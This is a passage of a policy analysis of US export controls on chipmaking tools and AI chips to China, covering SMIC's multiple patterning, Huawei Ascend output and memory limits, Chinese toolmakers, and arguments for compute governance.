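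China's objections are broader. When reporters asked about the Hua Hong letters, a foreign ministry spokesperson called on the United States to help keep global supply chains stable, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). Beijing also criticised American guidance in June 2026 on AI chips for the overseas units of Chinese firms, although lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it mostly clarified existing limits, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

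Companies also object that BIS can impose new rules without asking for comments first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations, allows this. The December 2024 rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, and BIS took comments afterwards, although exporters had until December 31 to comply with most of the rule.

BIS defends the reach of its rules mainly on security grounds. The 2018 law directs it to restrict goods that could make a significant contribution to another country's military potential, and BIS argues that advanced chips do so through weapons design, surveillance and military uses of AI. It also argues that the new rules "simply recognize" that tools already restricted when they come from the United States should face the same limits when they are made abroad with American technology. Otherwise a company could avoid the controls by moving its factory.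 BIS adds that it aimed the rules at particular tools and buyers and exempted countries able to run their own controls.

The Applied case supports the argument about moving factories, but it does not settle the dispute over jurisdiction because the machines were American. The US claim to jurisdiction over a machine built by a foreign company with no American parts depends on much weaker links to the United States. The exemptions reduce the conflict with the Netherlands and Japan, but the United States has not given up its claim, and BIS could remove the exemptions later.

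A foreign toolmaker's dependence on American suppliers may matter more than the legal argument. BIS can bar a company that breaks its rules from receiving American goods and punish anyone who supplies it anyway. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so such an order could stop its EUV production even if a Dutch court rejected the American claim. A toolmaker can reduce this risk by replacing American parts, and the 25 per cent limit gave it a reason to do so. For sales covered by the December 2024 rule, it would also have to find control chips made without American tools.

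## How far have the tool controls held back China's chipmaking?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes chips at 7 nm and slightly finer without any EUV machines. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling those machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it also restricted the best immersion DUV models. Chinese fabs kept buying older immersion models, and SMIC used them to match the transistor density of a process that TSMC runs with EUV. SMIC's process is good enough for Huawei's phone and AI chips, but each chip costs more to make and a smaller share of them work. Supporters of the controls think China will continue to lag, while critics think the restrictions gave China's own toolmakers the customers they had lacked.

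### Printing finer lines with older machines

ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion model in Chinese fabs, can print features about 38 nm wide. Lines of that width with equal gaps have a pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, of 76 nm. SMIC's newest process, N+3, has wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm, which no immersion machine can print in one exposure.

The simplest kind of multiple patterning splits a layer's pattern between two or more reticles. The fab exposes and etches the first set of lines, then exposes the second set in the gaps. For dense rows of parallel lines, fabs often prefer self-aligned double patterning, which makes the spacing less dependent on lining up two exposures:

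1. The lithography machine prints a row of lines at a pitch of 76 nm, and an etching tool carves them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each one stood.

The walls have a pitch of 38 nm and serve as a stencil for etching the layer below. If the fab repeats steps 2 to 4 on the walls, the pitch halves again to 19 nm. This is called quadruple patterning. The method makes only parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap. The fab also needs many more passes through deposition and etching tools, the two types of tool in which American companies are strongest.

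Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process, and measured thin slices of it under an electron microscope. The wires closest to the transistors repeat every 32.5 nm, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. The wires in the next two layers repeat every 38 and 40 nm, at the limit of double patterning. On TSMC's comparable N6 process, the tightest wiring they found repeats about every 40 nm, and none of it needed quadruple patterning.

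SMIC also saved space through design, for example by placing electrical contacts directly above the transistors' gates instead of beside them. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6.

Ahmad and Wagner found that, despite its similar density, the Kirin 9030 performs only about as well as leading Android phones from three years earlier. Apple's low-power processor core is 20 per cent faster at integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core, while using 1 watt rather than 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and some from Apple's use of newer TSMC processes. The physical measurements come from a few cuts through one phone chip, but they matter for AI because SMIC uses the same process to make the processors in Huawei's Ascend 950.

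### What each extra exposure costs

Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* quotes lithography specialist Chris Mack on the rule of thumb chipmakers used when EUV arrived. The rule was that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, so EUV was cheaper for layers that needed four or more. A fab without EUV therefore loses little money on a layer that needs two exposures and a lot on the finest layers.

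The extra exposures take up machine time. According to a published comparison reported in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multiple-patterning masks for the transistors and lowest wires, while a TSMC process with EUV needs about 10. An immersion machine that exposed 150 wafers an hour around the clock, roughly half the rated speed of ASML's best model, would make 108,000 exposures a month. That is enough for 10,800 wafers that need 10 exposures each, but only about 5,700 that need 19.

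The extra exposures also lower the yield, because each new pattern has to line up with everything below it and small errors add up. If each of the nine additional masks ruined 2 per cent of the chips, a yield of 80 per cent would fall to 67 per cent. Designers can leave more space around the features to make errors less harmful, but then the chips are bigger and fewer fit on a wafer.

In December 2026 the Hindustan Times reported an industry estimate that yields on advanced chips made this way are about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. On a wafer with room for 60 large chips, 48 work at 80 per cent and 24 at 40 per cent. If the wafer costs $10,000 to process, each good chip costs $208 at the higher yield and $417 at the lower, so the lower yield alone doubles the cost. If the added exposures also raise the cost of the wafer to $13,000 (an invented figure), each good chip costs $542,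 or 2.6 times as much as at the usual yield and wafer cost.

The nine extra masks could halve the yield by themselves only if each one ruined more than 7 per cent of the chips. So some of the yield gap probably comes from SMIC's shorter experience and its limited access to the best inspection tools.

The 40 per cent figure comes from unnamed insiders, but it fits another estimate. Tom's Hardware cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put SMIC's defect density at 7 nm near 0.14 per square centimetre, about twice TSMC's at its 5 and 6 nm nodes. At that density, the textbook formula gives a yield of 39 per cent for a 665-square-millimetre processor, like each of the two in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 57 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre one, like that in the newer Ascend 950. The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve its yield.

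### How much further SMIC can go

David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers are "not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner disagree. They estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, by using quadruple patterning on more layers and fitting the wires and transistors closer together. They consider each step plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the move to N+3 and to leave less room for error.

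Mack's view lies between the two. He does not expect SMIC's progress to stop, because it can always accept bigger chips, worse yields and longer production times. But he doubts that a 3 nm or 2 nm process could ever pay for itself without EUV. A government that wants the chips for strategic reasons may not need the process to be profitable.

Huawei's other plan, LogicFolding, is to stack two layers of transistors. According to Daily Sabah's *Huawei unveils chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions*, the company expects to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 but has given no independent performance data. The claimed density is the number of transistors in all layers divided by the area of one. The transistors would still be 5–7 nm, so the chip would use more power than a real 1.4 nm chip. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030, about two years after Nvidia stacks processors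 made on a much denser process.

### Machines and wafers

Most recent estimates put the number of immersion DUV machines in Chinese hands at about 340 to 350. The most detailed count is 343, from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants to ban all sales of such machines to China. It covers ASML machines imported between 2012 and early 2026 and leaves out foreign companies' fabs in China. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but questions some details. The Hindustan Times gives "at least 340", and *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, gives about 350. These figures may share a source, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

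Just under 300 of the 343 are models that can handle 7 nm-class work, and it is unclear how many of those are running. The Centre thinks Chinese fabs bought about 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, which means more than half the stock arrived after the Dutch restrictions of 2023. Tom's Hardware notes that these purchases would be about 70 per cent of ASML's worldwide immersion sales in both years and can't be checked against ASML's accounts. The accounts do show that China's share of ASML's machine revenue rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2024. The first effect of the controls on lithography was therefore to speed up purchases of everything still on sale.

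Estimates of advanced output differ much more:

- **High:** SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called this conservative.
- **Low:** The newspaper Nikkei reported in February 2026 that all of China made fewer than 20,000 wafers at these nodes, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Its sources said that China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030.

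The higher figure is for capacity and the lower one for output, which explains some of the difference if SMIC was not using all its lines. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was due to add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Such licensing weakens controls that name individual companies.

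China appears to have enough immersion machines to make advanced chips in far larger numbers than it does. If each wafer needs 19 exposures and each machine can make 108,000 exposures a month, 60,000 wafers a month would occupy about 11 machines. Tripling that to allow for the remaining layers, repairs and delays gives roughly 30, or a tenth of China's suitable machines. Most of the others probably make older logic chips and memory, and a fab could reassign some of them. Other tools, poor yields and a shortage of engineers with the right experience are more likely to limit SMIC's advanced production in 2026 than the number of lithography machines is.

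### Huawei's Ascend chips and the memory limit

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Its model starts from the memory available for each type of chip, and the total matches a figure the Wall Street Journal reported. The table shows the estimated mix for 2026.

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from China's CXMT | 750,000 |
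| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips would use Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using memory that moves data at less than half the speed, so it mainly suits the first stage of answering a request, when an AI model reads the input.

Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. On this measure, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent across the range of Epoch AI's estimates. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's position, because its software is less mature and makes poorer use of the hardware.

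The supply of processors seems less tight than the supply of memory. Each Ascend 950 has two processors of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 of these processors fit on a wafer. At a 40 per cent yield, one wafer gives enough for 28 Ascends, so the 1.07 million 950s in the table need a little over 3,000 wafers a month. Even the low estimate of China's advanced output is several times that. Phone chips and other companies' AI processors take much of the rest, but the comparison supports Epoch AI's conclusion that HBM is the limit.

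Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, although CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. The smuggling figures are much weaker evidence, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

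Tool controls explain only part of this shortage. The United States also restricted HBM directly, and CXMT is new to making it. Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT gets about a third as much memory from each wafer as its Western competitors, and attributes only around a third of that gap to CXMT's older process. Micron developed a competitive generation of DRAM entirely without EUV, and the bank thinks CXMT can do the same for the next generation it needs. Multiple patterning is easier for memory than for processors because memory's patterns are very repetitive.

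Morgan Stanley also expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent in 2030. This is compatible with Epoch AI's low figures, because a country that imports fewer Nvidia chips becomes more self-sufficient even if its own output is still small.

### China's own tools

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly, but much less in lithography than in other areas. Bernstein puts local suppliers' share of tool sales in China at under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026. China's semiconductor industry association gives a higher figure of 35 per cent of fabs' purchases in 2025, above the government's 30 per cent target. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* breaks the association's figure down by type of tool.

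| Type of tool | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and film deposition | over 40% |
| Metrology | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| All tools | 35% |

The association has an interest in reporting that the industry beat its target. Since the end of 2025 the government has also required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, so their share can rise even if their tools don't improve.

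Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of about $4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. KLA had $3.2 billion in the third quarter alone, so Tom's Hardware seems wrong to rank Naura ahead of it by sales that year. In March 2026 Naura's head, SMIC's co-founder and two other executives called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, makes older "dry" DUV lithography machines, which have no water under the lens. SMEE says fabs have processed more than 10 million wafers with them, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. Immersion machines, which do use water, are much harder to make. SMEE announced one in 2023, but Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* found no evidence that any chipmaker had used it in mass production.

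### The immersion machine of July 2026

On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent. The next day, Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had reportedly taken over engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. On July 30, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them.

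Five machines in a year is a small number to call "mass production", since ASML sells about 130. The plan for 2027 is 20. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. But Reuters relied on a single unnamed source for the name, Aishengna has not shown a machine in public, and nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next, which matters most for multiple patterning. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng model, which SMIC began testing in 2025, with an ASML machine from 2008.

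Aishengna also depends on foreign suppliers. Many critical parts come from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026. A fab also needs a matching machine to coat and develop the photoresist, and Tokyo Electron has about 90 per cent of that market. Chinese companies hold less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion photoresist, and the best-known Chinese maker of lithography lasers has only a prototype for older machines. Future export controls could cover all of these products.

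Forecasters disagree about when Chinese immersion machines will matter:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| UBS, a bank | High-volume production within two to five years, so 2028 to 2031 |
| Xiang Ligang, an industry figure in Beijing | Chinese lithography gradually becomes competitive between 2028 and 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | A commercially viable machine for 7 nm between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035 |

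UBS sees the growth in Chinese patents as a sign of progress, according to TrendForce (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that Xiang was speaking to the state-run Global Times. The forecasts also cover different achievements, since a factory could make many machines for 28 nm chips years before it built one that a fab would choose for 7 nm.

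The engineer @lithos_graphein thinks even the earlier estimates are much too optimistic. The engineer argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, but Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs because those fabs build their processes around ASML's specifications. Nikon's sales support this. It sold 11 immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. But Nikon's customers are free to choose ASML, while the Chinese government can tell fabs to buy Aishengna's machines and can pay for the bad wafers.

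### Work on EUV

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine produces EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer, and in August 2026 Tom's Hardware still described it as having made no chips. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, with Huawei coordinating.

China's EUV light sources are still far too weak for commercial production. One Chinese group has reached about 100 watts with a design based on an electrical discharge, compared with around 600 watts from ASML's production machines. Another group converts 3.42 per cent of a solid-state laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 per cent. The remaining work could take years. ASML needed most of a decade to go from its first pre-production machine to one suited to volume production, even with Zeiss already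 making the mirrors. China has to develop the mirrors too, although its engineers know that ASML's design works and some have worked there.

The government aims to make chips with the machine by 2028. Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic, and UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within the next decade. Even a machine that worked in a laboratory would need further development before it could print thousands of wafers a day.

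### A lasting lag, or a new industry?

Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. Chinese state media often take the opposite view. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) quotes an investor who says China finds its own solution every time America restricts exports. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. He may be right, but ASML would lose sales under the Act. Both views are hard to test because nobody can observe a China that kept full access to foreign tools.

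The measurements of SMIC's chips are the best evidence of a lag, because they show the extra patterning directly. But they compare SMIC with TSMC, and isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing SMIC with how it would have done with EUV. SMIC was already behind before the controls. It began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent, and its N+3 process arrived about five years after TSMC's N6, so the gap in density has barely grown. The controls may have stopped SMIC from catching up, but it might not have caught up anyway, since Samsung and Intel both fell behind TSMC despite having EUV machines.

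Huawei is a better before-and-after comparison, since the company and many of its engineers stayed the same. In 2020 it was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process. After the United States cut it off from TSMC late that year, it had no advanced phone chip of its own until 2023, when SMIC made one at 7 nm. Its best chip in 2025 was still less dense than the one it had sold in 2020. The sanctions clearly set Huawei back five years or more, but they did so first by taking away its foundry, and the limits on SMIC's tools then made that loss hard to repair.

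Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2025 overstated what Chinese fabs could make alone, which makes the controls look less effective than they were. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a front company in 2024, and many 910C chips contain processors from those wafers and memory made by Samsung.

The main evidence for the view that the controls built China's tool industry is timing. Local toolmakers' share of sales has more than doubled since 2021, and the broad American controls began in October 2022. But China wanted its own tools much earlier. Kwang and Lee recount in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that China founded the toolmaker SMEE in 2002 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, four years before the United States blacklisted Huawei. Even so, Chinese fabs still bought more than 90 per cent of their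 tools abroad in 2021. Fabs that could buy freely had little reason to risk their yield on untested local machines. The threat of losing foreign supplies gave them a reason, so the controls probably did add demand that the plans had failed to create.

The size of that effect is uncertain, because China's government introduced subsidies and its domestic purchase rule over the same years, partly in response to the controls. Makioka and Zhang's study of Japanese chemicals suggests a partial test. Researchers could compare the types of tool that the United States restricted in 2022 with similar unrestricted types, and check whether Chinese suppliers gained more in the restricted ones. This would not capture the controls' full effect on the programme, because a fab that fears new restrictions will also look for local versions of tools it can still buy.

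Chinese companies have done worst in lithography, where the restrictions are oldest, because lithography machines are the hardest to build. Losing foreign supplies is therefore not enough to create a local industry. @lithos_graphein adds that continued sales of ASML's older immersion machines leave no room for a Chinese rival. On that view, partial controls hold China back better than a total ban, which would give Aishengna every fab in the country as a customer, along with any ASML machines that ASML could no longer service.

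Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, whom Kwang and Lee interviewed, accepts that the controls slowed China at the top end in the short term. He thinks Beijing's advantage is that it can keep funding the industry without worrying about returns. The available evidence fits that assessment better than either of the simpler claims. The controls have probably made China's AI chips scarcer and more expensive through 2026 and helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools. The length of the lag depends mainly on EUV. Counting from the 2019 ban, China will need 11 years to make chips with its own EUV machine if Reuters' sources are right, and at least 17 if UBS is right.

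## How much does control of tools and chips limit AI development?

Restricting chipmaking tools holds back AI only if fewer tools lead to fewer chips, less compute and weaker AI systems. Public estimates are good enough to quantify most of these steps, but they are less precise for the later ones.

### From a wafer to compute

At a yield of 40 per cent, 56 of the 140 Ascend 950 processors on an SMIC wafer work. Nvidia's main AI chips use processors about twice as big, so about 60 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 80 per cent, which is probably generous for such large processors, TSMC gets 48 working ones. Both companies put two processors in each AI chip.

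Epoch AI counts the Ascend 950 as about half of an Nvidia H100. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined arithmetic power of 23 million H100s, or almost four H100s per chip.

| One wafer | Huawei, made by SMIC | Nvidia, made by TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Working processors | 56 | 48 |
| AI chips, at two processors each | 28 | 24 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.5 | 3.9 |
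| H100-equivalents per wafer | 14 | 94 |

A TSMC wafer supplies nearly seven times as much compute as an SMIC wafer, although it holds fewer working processors. Part of the difference comes from transistor density. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the density of SMIC's best process. Bigger processors and better designs explain the rest.

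On these assumptions, Nvidia's entire 2026 output takes only about 20,000 wafers a month. If SMIC used that many wafers only for Ascend 950s, Huawei could make chips equivalent to 3.4 million H100s a year, or 15 per cent of Nvidia's output. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei to about a quarter of that.

The tools that matter most to Chinese AI in 2026 are therefore those for making HBM. Epoch AI expects this to change. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. The limits on SMIC's process would then matter more than they do now.

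### Who has the compute

In 2025 Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips, by the higher estimates, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Chris McGuire used the same Huawei figure in a December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. According to The Wire China, he calculated that Huawei's chips amounted to 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's processing power that year. Epoch AI estimates that the figure for 2026 is under 4 per cent. McGuire favours export controls, but the two estimates use similar methods and both put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

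Each estimate compares only one company with another. Including Cambricon and other Chinese designers would narrow the gap, but including Google's own AI chips would widen it, since Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI.

China has a larger share of the world's compute than its chip production suggests, because it has also imported chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the shares at about 75 and 15 per cent, but counted only the large clusters in its dataset. The United States probably has five to seven times as much AI compute as China.

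### The case for controlling compute

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues set out the argument that compute is the best place for governments to intervene in AI. They gave four reasons:

- Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre with a huge power supply. Only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the one that Microsoft used to train models like GPT-4.
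- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their performance.
- Very few companies make it.

They then rated the other ingredients of AI on the same properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
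| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Made by few | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but history supports some of them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm that anyone could copy once its inventors published it.

Sastry and colleagues argue that control of compute would help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules. They point out that a government that finds a data centre still does not know what is running inside. It would need reports from the owner, which could threaten customers' privacy. Controls on large clusters also miss specialised systems that need little compute but could be dangerous, such as some military ones.

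### Keeping the supply chain narrow

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses the same properties to argue for preserving a narrow supply chain. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about advanced AI. He asks whether governments could still halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to. His plan would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and move large clusters and all new AI chips into monitored data centres.

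Chip controls have to work before anyone trains a dangerous model, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs but running it takes only a few, and nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse and continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. New chips are easier to track than chips already sold because they come from only a few factories. He therefore recommends that governments use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the number of factories small, or at a minimum allow exports only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

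Barnett also expects any workable agreement to start with the United States and China, but controls could make that harder. If they lead China to build a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors would have a second set of factories to watch, and China would no longer need anything from the existing ones. In the meantime, the controls keep Chinese production small, which makes it easier to track.

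*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting chips through their hardware. Those most useful for checking a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are also the least developed. The paper cites an estimate that meters need 18 months to 4 years of development, and then 4 more years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers had started in 2026, the meters would be in place between about 2032 and 2034. China could be making chips with its own EUV machines by then, if Reuters's sources, who expect this in 2030, are right.

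### How a compute gap becomes a lag

Chinese models are much closer in capability to American ones than the compute figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones at four to eight months. That estimate doesn't compare the two countries directly, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

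A short lag might seem to prove that compute hardly matters. A simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and both developers improve at the same rate. The follower's lag is then:

lag in years = ln(X) ÷ ln(g × h)

X is how many times more compute the leader has, g is the yearly growth in training compute, and h is the yearly gain in efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts g at 4.1. For h, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

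| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if efficiency grows 60-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times (roughly the United States and China) | 9 months | 4 months |
| 25 times (roughly Nvidia and Huawei in 2026) | 15 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 10 months |

The measured seven-month gap is about what this model predicts when the leader has between 4 and 25 times as much compute as the follower. The gap is therefore compatible with compute being very important, because progress is so fast that even a large compute disadvantage delays the follower by only months.

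The model leaves out several things that affect the lag. A follower can shorten it by reading published research and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An American developer would lengthen it by keeping its algorithms secret. Benchmarks also measure the best model each side can produce, while a shortage of compute may mainly limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although lower prices and a different market could also explain the gap.

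The calculation also shows why the growth of a rival's compute matters more than its level. A follower whose compute stopped growing would need 1.3 to 2.3 years to match each year of the leader's progress, so it would fall further behind every year. No existing control stops China's compute from growing, because China continues to make, import and rent chips.

### Ways around the controls

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips at high speed, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack, and the company plans to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area. But the chips in the larger system cannot all exchange data at full speed, so the software has to keep heavy communication between neighbouring chips. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model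 on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Older chips also lose importance quickly. The compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If total compute grows at the same rate, a stockpile that was 10 per cent of the world's compute falls to 4 per cent a year later. Controls on new chips can therefore work without removing the old ones.

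Smuggling had probably brought China more compute by the end of 2025 than Huawei made that year. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, which makes the 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025 equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. The estimate of smuggled chips is very uncertain because most of the evidence comes from cases that were detected.

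Customers can rent chips abroad without smuggling any. The US Commerce Department began to restrict these rentals in November 2026, but Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others.

| Weak point | What tool controls can do | What chip and data-centre controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and copying | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Many weaker chips | Limit how many China makes | Limit imports, but not chips already in China |
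| Diversion | Nothing for foreign chips | Reduce it through tracking and inspections |
| Remote access | Nothing | Stop much of it, if operators check their customers |

Developers could also train a single model across many small clusters. Barnett reports that both large AI companies and smaller groups are publishing methods for doing this. This approach would weaken a treaty that relies on watching big data centres more than it would weaken export controls, because developers would still have to get the chips.

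### Selling American chips to China

American policy on chip sales changed direction twice in a year. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has faster memory. According to McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, it was far better for training AI than any other chip then available in China.

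Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11, 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. If most of them were H200s, they would have given China about as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

None of those chips had shipped by May. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, about 2 per cent of its revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is just under 100,000 chips. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and expected no data-centre revenue from China in the next quarter. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason.

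Supporters of Nvidia's chip sales to China argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. An Nvidia spokesperson also told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already run well on domestic hardware. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, replies that Huawei can't fill the gap because the equipment controls stop Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. If that is right, the equipment controls make a ban on chip sales worthwhile, because a country that could make plenty of its own chips would lose little if Nvidia stopped selling to it.

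The Institute for Progress also argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains from each H200 exported, because Nvidia could use the same scarce production capacity to make a more powerful chip for an American customer. It says 250,000 H200s have already been made for China. The argument holds only while factories are full. If supply caught up with demand, an extra H200 for China would no longer reduce the compute available to American buyers.

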